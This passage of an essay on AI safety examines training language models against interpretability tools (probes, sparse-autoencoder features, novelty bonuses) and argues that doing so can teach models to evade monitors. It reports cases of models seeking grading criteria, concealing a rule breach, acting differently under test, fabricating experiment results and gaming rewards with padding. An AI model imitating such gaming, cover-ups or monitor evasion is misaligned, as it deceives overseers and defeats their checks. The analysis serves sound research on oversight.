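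Nanda also speculates that training on internals purely to improve capabilities, such as writing cleaner code, would damage audits much less than training on them to make a model safe. If he is right, a novelty bonus for mathematics should be one of the less damaging uses, but he gives no experiment to support his guess.

He is similarly cautious about the whole programme, and doesn't know whether using it in the most advanced models would do more good than harm. He wants researchers to find out whether a new probe still works after training against an old one, and how much harder a probe is to defeat when no gradient passes through it. He also wants them to find out whether training that breaks probes would break activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's hidden states. Many critics would rather use interpretability only to check finished models. As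 a compromise, Goodfire suggests using tools that need little compute for training and slower, more thorough ones for the final tests.

### Keeping the loop open

In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees with the critics about language models, calling the straightforward version of using interpretability tools to train them almost certainly a very bad idea. But he thinks a different kind of system, such as the human brain, could avoid the most obvious failure.

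People feel distress when they learn that a friend they can't see or hear is suffering. Byrnes infers that the brain's built-in reward system responds to a belief, which is a pattern in the brain's learned world model. In his terms, the brain already trains itself on an interpretability readout.

He argues that this can work because the brain stores beliefs and desires in different places and updates them in different ways. Beliefs change when predictions turn out to be wrong, and desires change in response to reward. As a simplified model, he treats desire as a linear function of belief:

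value = v · b

The vector b represents a plan as the agent understands it, and v holds the learned weights that make the plan attractive or unattractive. For example, a plan to make money by deceiving a friend might have b = (1, 1), where the first entry stands for deception and the second for profit. If v is (0, 1), the plan has a value of 1 and the agent pursues it. Suppose a detector reads the first entry of b and triggers a penalty, which changes v to (−2, 1). The value falls to −1 and the agent drops the plan. The detector still works because b is still (1, 1). If the penalty could also change b, training might instead set its first entry to 0, and the detector would miss a plan that is just as deceptive.

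Byrnes describes this by saying that the loop doesn't close, because the reward never directly changes the beliefs that the detector reads. (McGrath's closed loop is a different idea, in which developers use what they observe to adjust the training.)

On 13 February 2026, Byrnes added a correction about an agent that could deceive people in two ways, only one of which triggers the detector. The reward can't directly create the undetected kind of deception. But if the agent happens to try it, the reward will make it more common, and partial rewards could lead the agent to it in small steps. Byrnes still considers the design much less obviously doomed than the version for language models, because the reward can't directly rewrite what the agent believes.

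He thinks people also find ways around their own detectors. In a reply to a reader, he suggests that some autistic adults find the innate reaction to eye contact overwhelming and learn to avoid setting it off. They can still tell that someone is angry, but knowing this no longer produces the automatic reaction.

Byrnes calls the separation of beliefs and desires a huge difference between brains and language models. In ordinary training, a GRPO update can change any layer of a language model, including the layers that compute the features a probe reads. Another reader proposes gradient routing, which confines particular updates to chosen weights, so that rewards from interpretability tools would change only the weights responsible for desires. It isn't clear that a language model has such weights, or that developers could create them without making the model less capable.

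Computing the reward from a frozen copy of the model provides part of the separation. The reward can't alter the features it is computed from, as Byrnes requires. But those features belong to the copy, and the features that produce the trained model's behaviour can still change, whereas Byrnes's design protects the beliefs the agent acts on. In a reply under his own post, williawa ranks the options from best to worst: Byrnes's design, a reward from a frozen copy, a reward from live features, and passing the gradient through the probe.

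RepExp has the same partial protection as RLFR, and Byrnes's correction applies to it almost unchanged. If a model happens to add an odd digression to a correct proof, the bonus may reinforce the digression, much as curious agents in NetHack learned to collect useless messages. An elliptical bonus involves no detector to evade, so this failure wastes training but doesn't specifically reward hiding anything. Byrnes's argument doesn't support ReLaX, because ReLaX's gradient passes directly into the live hidden states that it scores.

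## The case for keeping interpretability out of training

Critics of RLFR and similar methods want developers to keep interpretability tools out of training, because training on a tool's readings changes what those readings mean. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He argued that if developers penalise a model whenever a detector finds a harmful thought, they select partly for better thoughts and partly for harmful thoughts that are harder to detect.

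Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a blog post from March 2025, turned the argument into a rule. If a model produces an output X by a method M, and developers analyse M with a technique T, they should train only on X, never on M or T, because they need T to detect misbehaviour. The post responded to OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), which reported that penalising "bad thoughts" in a model's written reasoning made it hide its intent. Mowshowitz applies the rule to interpretability techniques in general.

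Read literally, the rule also forbids RepExp, because hidden states are part of M even when the reward measures only how unusual they are. It's less clear that the reason for the rule applies to RepExp.

### Which steps need a detector

Zvi's reasoning assumes that the tool detects misbehaviour, which an elliptical bonus doesn't do. Broken into steps, the argument has some premises that depend on a detector and some that don't:

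| Premise | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| 1. Overseers need some evidence about a model that training has not shaped. | Any reward |
| 2. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, including changes that developers did not want. | Any reward |
| 3. If a detector lowers the score for misbehaviour, the misbehaviour it misses keeps its score. | Only with a detector |
| 4. Undetected misbehaviour therefore becomes a larger share of what remains, and a clean reading stops being good evidence of good behaviour. | Only with a detector |
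| 5. Other tools read the same hidden states, so changes to those states can make the other tools less accurate too. | Any reward whose training changes the hidden states |

A novelty bonus doesn't use a detector, so its main risk to oversight is that probes go out of date as the model's hidden states change. An out-of-date probe can misjudge both honest and dishonest answers, whereas training against a probe concentrates its mistakes in the dishonest answers, where they matter most.

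### A test that training has already used

Suppose a developer trains a model until a truthfulness probe stops flagging its biographies. The model may have stopped inventing estates like Kylemore Manor, or it may have learned to describe them in a way that the probe scores as true. The developer can't tell from the probe which happened, because it flags nothing in either case.

Suppose 100 such training runs produce 80 honest models and 20 dishonest ones that have learned to pass the probe. All 100 models pass, so a developer who picks one can be 80% confident that it is honest, the same as without the probe. If the developer adds a held-out check, a test that training never used, and it catches 90% of the dishonest models and passes every honest one, 80 honest models and two dishonest ones remain. A model that passes then has a 98% chance of being honest.

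The benefit depends on the two tests making different mistakes. If the second test is a probe with similar blind spots, it might catch only 20% of the models that fooled the first. Sixteen dishonest models would then remain, and the developer's confidence would rise only to 83%.

This argument supports keeping some good tests out of training, but not necessarily all of them. Some researchers would accept any measure as a training signal if developers hold back others whose errors are unrelated to it. This is fairly easy with probes, because a developer can fit a second one on different data or at a different layer. But researchers don't yet know how closely the errors of different probes are related, and a developer who trains on one reliable tool after another will eventually have none left for testing.

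Yudkowsky has a further reason to want spare tests. In the same essay, on MIRI's website, he accepts that people could solve the problem of aligning very capable AI if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he expects that they will have to succeed on the first critical try. A developer who can try again may learn from relying on a test that has stopped working, but with only one try that mistake could be final.

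### Selection over many rounds

Some critics compare the problem to natural selection. In one version, a robot monitors the amygdala, a brain region involved in anger, throughout human evolution. Whenever the population passes a million, the robot removes the half with the angriest readings. People become calmer at first, but evolution eventually produces anger in a region the robot doesn't monitor. People are then as angry as before, and their anger is harder to detect.

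The same thing can happen to a model that has no intention of deceiving anyone. Suppose that for every 900 honest answers, a model gives 90 that cheat in ways a probe detects and 10 that cheat in ways it misses. Cheating passes more tests, so each round of training for capability triples both kinds relative to the honest answers. Using the probe as a penalty removes 90% of the cheating it can detect. After three rounds of capability training, the results are:

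| Use of the probe as a penalty | Answers that cheat | Answers the probe flags |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 75% | 67.5% |
| Once | 36% | 17% |
| In every round | 23% | 0.2% |

The model cheats least when the penalty applies in every round, so the penalty improves behaviour. But the probe then flags only one answer in 500, although nearly a quarter are dishonest. A developer who never used the penalty would see cheating in two thirds of the answers and could repair the faulty tests that reward it. That repair would work against both kinds of cheating, whereas the penalty affects only the kind the probe can detect.

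One proposed compromise is to train on interpretability tools only once, at the very end, so that no later capability training could spread the misbehaviour that survives. Developers would base their safety tests on the version from before this step, and trust the new version no more than the old one. Companies often use the opposite order, first training a model to be harmless and honest by judging its text, then training it further to succeed at tasks. The selection argument applies there too, even if the training doesn't use hidden states.

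A novelty bonus could speed this process up if developers also used a detector as a penalty, though the bonus doesn't drive the process by itself. Selection depends on variety, and the bonus is meant to make a model try unusual answers, which might include kinds of cheating that are new to the detector.

### Influence without a reward

Leaving a detector out of the reward doesn't remove all of its influence on training. Zvi considers this the hard part of following the rule and quotes a fable by the researcher Davidad, in which Frog puts a model's written reasoning in a box that blocks gradients. Toad points out that there is still selection pressure.

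If developers fix a badly written exercise after a monitor catches a model exploiting it, they have changed the training because of what the monitor found. Similar exercises that the monitor missed stay in use. In a passage that Zvi quotes, OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that such fixes might push a model toward cheating that their monitor can't find, though they had seen no evidence of this.

However, the amount of pressure varies enormously, as a rough count of what Zvi calls "bits of optimization pressure" shows. A developer who uses a probe to choose the best of eight finished models gets at most three bits of selection from it, since three yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one of eight. A yes-or-no penalty on each of 512 answers in each of 300 training steps can supply up to 153,600 bits. Going by these figures, which are both upper limits, occasional repairs seem far less dangerous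 than a reward.

### What overseers would lose

The best public example of what the rule protects is Anthropic's examination of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026), the company trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the network, then looked for features that matched a list of concepts, including deception, reward hacking and awareness of being tested.

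During training, Anthropic periodically sampled transcripts, recorded each feature's highest activation, and flagged a transcript if that value was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set. A system based on Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded those with an innocent explanation, such as a model reading about deception or writing fiction. People then reviewed the most worrying groups.

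In one flagged transcript, a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" became active as the model searched the file system to learn how its work would be scored. It eventually found the grading criteria. In another, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, and a feature for guilt over wrongdoing became active. The workaround produced a valid solution, so a reward for correct results would have reinforced it. Anthropic worried that training on such episodes could teach the model to ignore restrictions more generally.

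Anthropic writes that it "never used feature activations as a direct training signal", though it sometimes fixed problems it had found through the features. Zvi warns about this kind of indirect influence, but it puts much less pressure on the features than a reward would.

Features can also help overseers tell an accident from a deliberate act. In one case, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, but its search was too broad and returned the answer to its task. No worrying features were active while it wrote the search, which suggests a mistake. After the answer appeared, features for cheating became strongly active. The model then submitted the answer with a deliberately widened margin of error, and a feature for avoiding suspicion became active. Its written reasoning revealed the cover-up anyway, so the features were most useful for judging the original search.

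Anthropic relied less on SAE features when it looked for signs that the model recognised a test without mentioning it. It mainly used an activation verbaliser, a model that describes in words what a hidden state represents, along with a probe. It found signs of awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns in automated behavioural tests, and in most of those cases the model had not mentioned a test. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. Only seven of about 2,700 turns of real coding work inside the company showed such signs.

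Anthropic also suppressed the directions associated with test awareness in an early version of the model. Misbehaviour rose moderately, especially cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model. This suggests that this awareness had made the model look somewhat better in tests than it otherwise would have.

Behavioural tests can't easily show whether a model's behaviour in tests is typical. If developers rewarded a model for low readings of test awareness, a reading of zero could mean either that the model no longer recognised tests or that it recognised them in a way the tools couldn't detect. The developers would then know less about how far to trust their other tests.

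Anthropic has since automated more of this work. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes a Claude model that investigates transcripts with a natural language autoencoder, another tool that turns hidden states into descriptions. The investigator looks for places where the descriptions differ from what the model under investigation wrote. In one coding session, Mythos 5.1 reported that its second design for a computer opponent had won decisively in its "runs". But it had no tools for running code, and the descriptions of its hidden states included the phrase "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment".

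The investigator examined transcripts that had already raised concerns, mostly from an early version of the model, so these cases don't show how common such fabrication is. Anthropic didn't consider any of the patterns it found a sign of significant misalignment. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at controlling the content of its written reasoning. If that ability grows, written reasoning will become less reliable as evidence, and hidden states will matter more.

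Unspoken awareness of tests may be growing too. In November, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compared Anthropic's figures for several models. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher out of 10 for test awareness in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. A score of 6 means the readings connect the awareness to a specific choice the model made. These figures count whole transcripts and come from a different method, so they aren't comparable with the 7.6% of turns for Mythos Preview. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

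A novelty bonus could interfere with Anthropic's screening even though it doesn't reward concealment. The method flags activations that are extreme relative to a calibration set, and a model trained to produce varied hidden states may reach extreme values more often for harmless reasons. If the share of transcripts above the threshold rose from 1% to 3%, screening 100,000 transcripts would give reviewers 3,000 flags instead of 1,000. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of flags, but real misconduct would then have to produce more extreme activations to be flagged. This is a prediction based on how the method works, and it would be easy to test by running the same screen on models trained with and without the bonus.

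### Whether the tools are good enough to protect

Some researchers reply that interpretability is not yet a proven check, so training on it would lose little. Anthropic's examination of Mythos Preview partly supports this. The probe for test awareness was noisy and agreed only weakly with the activation verbaliser, which can produce false details. In one transcript where the model deleted a test file, the verbaliser repeatedly described thoughts about a grader, but no SAE feature matched them. Anthropic suspects the SAE was at fault, perhaps because it was too small to have learned the feature.

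But an imperfect check can still be informative. In the example of the 100 models, a held-out check that caught only half of the dishonest ones would raise a developer's confidence from 80% to 89%. An unreliable tool also makes a poor reward, because training will reinforce whatever misbehaviour the tool misses. A tool that could detect every thought would be safe to train on. Byrnes allows for this in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, but calls it a long shot. The rule is most useful for tools between these extremes, which can inform an overseer but would not withstand training.

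Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* gives a different reply. It argues that evidence from a model's internals alone is unlikely to convince enough people to take costly action, such as withdrawing the model. Suppose an interpretability tool indicates that an action would have terrible consequences, but no human can understand why, even after an explanation. Redwood Research doubts that decision-makers would act on this, even if the tool had strong theoretical and experimental support.

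If that is right, interpretability can't be the final proof that a model is dangerous, but it can still help overseers find proof that others will accept. A detector might lead them to an input on which the model does something plainly harmful, although they must not search so hard that any model would look bad. It might also help them judge whether an act of sabotage was deliberate. Even without public proof, a company's own staff could supervise a suspect model more closely, and a warning could trigger commitments the company made in advance.

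Anthropic's screening worked in much this way. Anyone can understand why a model shouldn't search for its grading criteria, but someone first had to find, among many transcripts, the one where a model did. A detector made less accurate by training would be worse at finding such cases, so there is a strong reason to protect detectors even if one accepts Redwood Research's argument.

However, Redwood Research does not endorse a complete ban on training against such detectors. It suggests that researchers could study how to remove misalignment by "iterating (or even training)" against them, and that more robust detectors would be more useful for this. It recommends that researchers either use a model's internals to look for behavioural evidence or make their detectors robust and cheap enough for such use. One reader asked how iterating differs from optimising, since either could leave misalignment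 that the detector no longer finds. The difference is at least partly one of degree, since choosing among eight models optimises against the detector less than rewarding thousands of answers does.

### Whether hiding is easier than changing

Another group of critics rejects the blanket rule and, like Nanda, asks whether training would more easily disguise the features or change the model's behaviour. They think this depends on how much the disguise would damage the model's computation and how strongly the rest of training favours the behaviour.

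A model might avoid being shut down because staying active helps it achieve almost any goal. Many kinds of training would reward that behaviour, so it would be hard to remove. Training against a linear probe on SAE features would be a bad idea, because the model could probably keep the behaviour and represent it in a way the probe misses.

Now suppose that early in training a model picks up a shortcut it doesn't need, and that developers can detect the shortcut from structures that its useful reasoning also depends on. Disguising those structures would make the model worse at its task, while giving up the shortcut would do it little harm, so training against the readout would be more likely to work. But this case requires a tool that reads the deep structure of a model's thinking, and people who make this argument doubt that most developers who train on probes have good reason to think their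 probes do this.

Goodfire proposes sorting a gradient into labelled features and then choosing which of them to train. One critic raises a similar objection, that this helps only if developers can identify and correctly interpret every component. Otherwise, the critic argues, the training pressure moves into the components that developers haven't labelled or don't fully understand.

Judging each case separately allows useful methods that a ban would rule out, but it leaves the decision to developers who benefit from approving them. Zvi points out that training away the visible signs of misbehaviour immediately makes a model look better, while much of the long-term harm falls on other people. Under light training pressure, a model may also stop misbehaving because that is easier to learn than fooling the monitor, and learn to fool it only under much more pressure. A developer who judged the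 method by its first few hundred training steps could therefore see real improvement and have no warning of what further training would do.

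## Can a model earn the reward by changing its representations instead of its behaviour?

It helps to check whether training puts optimisation pressure on the features before asking whether disguising a feature is easier than changing a behaviour. For a reward computed from hidden states, we can mostly answer the first question with a short calculation.

### Two ways to raise an expected reward

Suppose a model with weights θ writes answer y with probability π(y; θ) and receives the reward r(y; θ). The weights appear in the reward because the hidden states behind the score may come from the same network. The expected reward is

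J(θ) = Σ π(y; θ) r(y; θ)

where the sum runs over all possible answers. The product rule gives its gradient:

∇J = Σ π(y; θ) r(y; θ) ∇log π(y; θ) + Σ π(y; θ) ∇r(y; θ)

The left-hand sum, the answer term, makes high-reward answers more likely. The right-hand sum, the feature term, changes how the network encodes each answer, so that the same text scores higher. A model trained on only the feature term could earn increasing reward while giving the same answers.

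With frozen features, the reward doesn't depend on θ, so ∇r is zero and the feature term vanishes. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) rewards varied answers using a separate pretrained encoder, so the answer term is the whole gradient. The same is true of RepExp because its hidden states come from the base model.

With live features, the result depends on whether the training update includes the derivative of the score. The standard policy-gradient formula, which Yang and colleagues give in their survey, contains no derivative of the reward. In a game, none is needed, because the reward comes from the environment and the agent's weights can't alter the score for a given move. Applying the same formula to live features drops the feature term, which accounts for how the weights change the score through the features.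 The update is then no longer the true gradient of J, but it puts no direct pressure on the features. A method that differentiates through a probe, or through a score like the one in ReLaX, keeps the feature term.

Even without the feature term, live features can drift as the model learns to write differently. Developers can also reintroduce the pressure through model selection. If they train twenty models and keep the one with the highest live bonus, they may select a network that inflates its own score. RepExp's developers avoided this by choosing checkpoints on pass@1.

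### Stretching one vector

The earlier example of the elliptical bonus had three common answers with the vector (1, 0) and an odd one with (0, 1). With λ = 1 and no subtraction of the mean, the odd answer's bonus was 1/2. Now suppose the network encodes the same odd answer as (0, 2):

Σ = [4 0; 0 5]

bonus = 2 × (1/5) × 2 = 4/5

The bonus has risen from 1/2 to 4/5 for identical text. For a vector (0, s), it is s²/(1 + s²).

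Suppose the model writes the odd answer a quarter of the time. If we ignore how that frequency affects the bonuses, expected reward rises at a rate of 0.25 as the odd answer becomes more likely, because its bonus is 0.25 higher than the common answer's. Expected reward also rises at a rate of 0.125 as the vector gets longer. GRPO uses only the first of these gradient terms, while training through the score uses both.

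A network can change its representations, at least in the last layer, without changing its behaviour at all. It computes the scores for possible next words as Wh, where h is the last hidden state and W is the output matrix. If training doubles the second entry of every h and halves the second column of W, Wh stays the same, and so does the probability the network gives to every text.

How much the stretch would earn depends on details that have little to do with security. RepExp subtracts the group's mean, which reduces the gain in the example to a rise from 0.45 to 0.59. The matrix Σ includes the vector being scored, so the vector's length nearly cancels when λ is small compared with the vectors. With λ at 0.01, the value in RepExp's training code, the bonus rises only from 0.745 to 0.748. GRPO's standardisation removes the remaining gain. If all four answers in a group are correct and three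 have equal bonuses, the fourth answer's advantage is +1.73 whether its higher bonus is 1/2 or 4/5. A developer who switched RepExp to live features would probably gain some accidental protection against stretching, but could lose it by changing λ or the advantage formula.

### Does the final normalisation layer block this?

Most current language models, including Qwen 2.5, rescale the hidden state just before the output matrix. For a raw vector x, the usual version computes

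hⱼ = gⱼ xⱼ / √(mean of the squared entries of x)

where gⱼ is a learned gain for coordinate j. RepExp reads the vector that enters the output matrix, so it reads the rescaled one. If the network doubles x, the denominator doubles too and h stays the same. That blocks the crudest kind of stretching.

The rescaling doesn't block the change described above, because the gain g₂ is applied afterwards. Training can double g₂, which lengthens (0, 1) to (0, 2), and halve the matching column of W to compensate. This requires a gradient through the score and live features, since a frozen copy keeps its original gains.

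Even with fixed gains, the network can raise the bonus by turning a vector instead of lengthening it. If three common answers are at (1, 0) and an odd one of length 1 is at an angle of 30 degrees to them, the odd answer's bonus is 0.13 with the mean subtracted and λ = 1. The bonus rises to 0.32 if the angle grows to 60 degrees. *ExTra* (2026) measures novelty by the angle between answers' vectors and ignores vector length. Only different text can change that angle, because the vectors come from a separate embedding model. Without the separate model, measuring by angle would not prevent the network from turning vectors.

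Averaging over tokens creates another loophole. The average of two token vectors of length 1 has length 1 if they point the same way, but 0.71 if they are at right angles. An answer whose tokens have similar hidden states therefore has a longer average vector. A model might achieve this by writing repetitive text, which would also work if a frozen copy of the model computed the hidden states.

### Text that looks new

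Freezing the features forces the model to change its text, but the new text doesn't have to be useful. Chen and colleagues ran into this problem with their method, DQO (diversity quality optimization), whose score is closely related to RepExp's.

DQO builds a table L of the dot products between k answers' vectors. The determinant of L is the squared volume the vectors span, which is close to zero if two answers are nearly the same. The score for answer i compares the determinants with and without it:

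scoreᵢ = ln [ det(L + I) / det(L₋ᵢ + I) ]

By a standard identity, this score equals ln(1 + e), where e is the elliptical bonus of answer i measured against the other answers, with λ = 1. In the running example, e is 1 for the odd answer, so its score is 0.69. DQO and RepExp measure the same thing, apart from the encoder and some scaling.

Chen and colleagues found that when the quality reward depended only on the final answer, the model solved the problem and then added random text. This raised the diversity score without lowering the quality reward, because the answer was still correct. They tried requiring answers to resemble the prompt, but the model got around that too. For their experiments on school mathematics, they used a learned reward model to score quality, even though a program could have checked the answers.

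This is the most direct evidence that a model can game this kind of novelty bonus. The encoder was fixed and the answers were right, so neither freezing the features nor checking correctness would have prevented it. However, the encoder was a separate model, and random text might affect a large language model's own hidden states differently. RepExp's averaging would probably not prevent this gaming, because if a model adds 100 random tokens to a 300-token solution, the padding makes up a quarter of the tokens averaged.

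A model can also exploit the particular formula used to reward diversity. Chen and colleagues asked a model to recommend a city to visit. After GRPO without a diversity reward, it named the same city repeatedly. When they rewarded the average distance between pairs of answers, two major cities dominated, because two distant clusters already have a high average distance. Rewarding the determinant produced the widest range of cities. For four answers, det(L + I) is 16 if all are at right angles to one another, but 9 if they form two identical pairs at right angles.

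### What the safeguards prevent

A bounded bonus limits how much a model can earn by changing its representations. In the running example, the vector (0, 10) would have a bonus of 100 if Σ included only the other answers. RepExp also includes the answer's own vector in Σ, so the bonus is 100/101 and can never exceed 1. DQO's score cannot exceed ln(1 + k), or about 2.2 for eight answers. The score had no lower bound before Chen and colleagues added the identity matrix, so similar answers could push the logarithm toward minus infinity and destabilise training.

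Even with a ceiling on the reward, a model still has an incentive to earn as much as the ceiling allows. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) explains that this incentive can be strong on hard problems, where correct answers are rare and varied ones are easy to produce, so a model can learn to pursue variety and neglect correctness. The method's reward shaping leaves the best possible policy unchanged, but training may never reach that policy. The method therefore clips the diversity reward and gives it only to correct answers.

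The ceiling also has to survive GRPO's standardisation, which cancels the small weight of RepExp's bonus in all-right groups. *ExTra* avoids this by adding novelty after standardising:

final advantageᵢ = GRPO advantageᵢ + γ × noveltyᵢ

If all eight answers are right, the GRPO advantages are zero and the novelty part keeps the size that γ sets.

If RepExp always projected onto the same few directions, training could favour text that happened to look unusual in them. Using a new random projection at every step prevents this. But projection is linear, so a vector that doubles in the full space also doubles in every projection. Padding that looks unusual in many directions will also look unusual after almost any projection. Tuyls and colleagues introduced the fresh projections to spread exploration over more directions, not to prevent gaming.

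Correctness gates stop a model from earning a novelty reward with wrong answers. *GARDO* (2025), a method for image generators, has a similar safeguard. It multiplies an image's advantage by its distance from the nearest other image in the group, as measured by a fixed encoder, but only if the advantage is positive. An advantage of 1 and a distance of 0.3 give 0.3, while an image with a negative advantage gains nothing from being bizarre. When all the answers in a group score the same, their advantages are zero and stay zero after multiplication. A language model trained this way would therefore lose the exploration that RepExp may get from groups where every answer is correct.

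A gate still lets through a correct answer with useless additions. For example, the frozen-reference bonus of Maniparambil and colleagues scores a solution by its 100 most surprising tokens, so a hundred tokens of nonsense could set the whole score, however ordinary the rest is. The researchers clip the standardised score at two standard deviations, which caps the gain, and they don't report that their model padded its solutions this way. A checker that rejected any text after the final answer would block the simplest padding, but not a digression in the middle of the solution.

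### Experiments with rewards for meaning

The other experiments reward what a feature means instead of how unusual it is. They are less direct evidence about novelty bonuses, but they show what can happen when a score computed from a model's internals rises and its performance doesn't.

*When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, presented at ICML in 2026, tested sparse-autoencoder (SAE) features as a reward for a simulated robot. The robot ran Octo-Base, a model that proposes short sequences of actions. Some SAE features reflected the task and its phases, and a small pilot linked them to success. The researchers then generated candidate sequences and reranked them to choose those with a high SAE reward. The chosen sequences had a much higher SAE reward than random ones, but the robot succeeded from only one of four starting seeds, the same as when the researchers chose sequences at random or by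 random features. The unmodified model succeeded on all four seeds, and the researchers' own sampler without reranking succeeded on three.

No training took place, so the network couldn't have changed its features. Reranking selected actions that scored well but didn't work. With only four seeds, the difference between one success and three could easily be due to chance, so the results don't show that reranking did harm. They are stronger evidence that a much higher internal reward brought no visible benefit.

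A student project at Stanford did train on a probe. In Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, the task was Countdown, in which a model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. The students used a half-billion-parameter Qwen model. Their linear probe read the hidden state at the end of the model's reasoning and predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUC of 0.98. They then trained the model for 100 steps with the probe's score as its only reward:

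| Training step | Probe score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 57.2% |
| 30 | 0.55 | 52.5% |
| 40 | 0.69 | 52.8% |
| 60 | 0.95 | 38.5% |
| 99 | 0.99 | 32.1% |

Accuracy fell by 25 points while the probe came to rate the answers as almost certainly right. There was little sign of a problem in the first 30 steps. A second run, started from an earlier version of the model, went wrong almost immediately. The accuracy of its first answers fell from 29.0% to 7.3%.

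The students traced the second run's failure to the wording of the model's outputs. They counted markers such as numbered steps and the stock phrases "step by step" and "verified". In ordinary training, 15% of outputs contained at least three markers, and the markers correlated with correct answers (0.32). After training on the probe, every output contained at least three, and the correlation was close to zero. When asked to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, the model answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which is 84.

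No gradient passed through the probe, although Yeung and Ramaswamy attribute the failure to giving the model "gradient access" to it. The probe read a reference copy of the model, reloaded from the latest checkpoint each round, and its score entered the reward as a plain number. The update contained only the answer term. Almost all the damage they document came through text, which can still affect the reward when the features are frozen.

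The students also tested whether training had changed the representation. Before training on the probe, pushing the hidden state along the probe's direction affected accuracy no more than pushing it in a random direction. Afterwards, at one of three strengths, accuracy was 8.3 points higher with the probe's direction than with a random one. The students conclude that training had partly turned a direction that only predicted correctness into one that influenced it. But with only 97 test cases, a difference of that size could easily arise by chance, and at the greatest strength the probe's direction did worse than the random one.

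The same probe was useful under weaker optimisation. Using it to choose the best of 16 answers raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. Training on the product of its score and the checker's also avoided the collapse, because a wrong answer could then earn at most 0.1. The resulting model scored 61.1% on its first answers, compared with 58.3% after ordinary training, but the gain was not significant in the students' stricter analysis. In a model three times the size, a probe was almost as accurate, and choosing the best of 16 answers gained 8.6 points, but the students used the probe's score as a reward only with the smaller model. All the experiments used Countdown.

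An elliptical bonus wouldn't reward using the same template in every answer. Subtracting the mean would remove much of what the template contributed, and an answer that dropped it would earn more. But the model would still tend to find an easy change in wording before a harder change in reasoning.

None of these experiments separates a change in the text from a change in how the model encodes it. In other studies, models learned to defeat monitors of their hidden states, so networks can change their features when training favours it. Those studies didn't use novelty bonuses.

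### Delusion boxes

Theorists studied similar failures before language models were common. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined an agent with a delusion box, a device that lets it rewrite its observations before they reach it. They asked which of four idealised agents would use the box.

An agent that maximises reward would program it to report the highest reward, 1, at every step. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to having such a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent assumes a perfect reward in worlds without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once

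P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

With an average reward of 0.5, the agent needs to be only two-thirds sure that the box exists. An agent whose goal is defined by its observations would fake observations that satisfy the goal. An agent that tries to predict its observations would make the box produce ones that are easy to predict.

The fourth agent seeks knowledge. It starts with a set of possible worlds, gives each a probability, and tries to eliminate as many as it can. Suppose eight equally likely worlds all contain a delusion box. Observations that the agent programs the box to produce are compatible with all eight worlds, so they eliminate none. Three informative observations of the real world could reduce the eight to four, then two, then one. Ring and Orseau conclude that the ideal knowledge seeker will not consistently use the box. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes that their arguments,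 though written formally, are not complete proofs.

The knowledge seeker's immunity may not extend to models trained with novelty bonuses, even though curiosity resembles a search for knowledge. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) says the immunity relies on the box being unable to generate truly random observations. If it could, the agent might prefer the box's endless surprises, much like a curious agent in front of a noisy television. A language model has such a source of surprise available, because it samples its words at random. An elliptical bonus also measures only whether the vector is unusual, not whether the answer has ruled anything out. RepExp's failure on high-temperature text suggests that unusual vectors can be far from useful ones.

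*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) expresses the general problem as r = d(ř), where ř is the reward the agent would receive if its sensors were accurate, r is the reward it observes, and d is the distortion, which the agent's actions can change. For a novelty bonus, ř would be a reward for a new method. Padding and stretching both raise r without changing ř.

### Tampering and ordinary gaming

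Padding and stretching are nevertheless different kinds of failure. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) define tampering with a reward's inputs as changing the relationship between the facts that matter and what the reward function observes, beyond the range its designers intended. Their example is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. An agent games the reward without tampering if it does something the designers didn't want but the reward function scores highly.

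By this definition, stretching a live hidden state is close to tampering, because the same answer now produces a different input to the bonus. Adding random text to a solution when the features are frozen is gaming, because the text is still mapped to a vector in the same way, but the formula rewards a useless addition.

One remedy that Everitt and colleagues analyse is close to a reward on hidden states. The designers compute the reward from the agent's beliefs instead of from observations that the agent could fake. An agent needs accurate beliefs to plan, so it has some reason not to corrupt them. However, two networks can encode the same belief differently. One might represent 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). If training moved an agent from one encoding to the other, a fixed reward function would start to encourage the opposite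 behaviour.

The team shows that an agent's incentive to influence changes to its encoding depends on how it plans. An agent that expects to act on the new encoding later may try to prevent the change so that it keeps pursuing its present objective. One that plans as if its encoding will stay the same has no reason to influence it. The second result requires a fixed reward function and an agent whose internal model affects the world only through its actions.

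Belief-based rewards work only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. Otherwise the agent can seek out beliefs that the function misinterprets. A probe is at least meant to identify what an internal state represents, whereas an elliptical bonus rewards any unusual state, regardless of its meaning.

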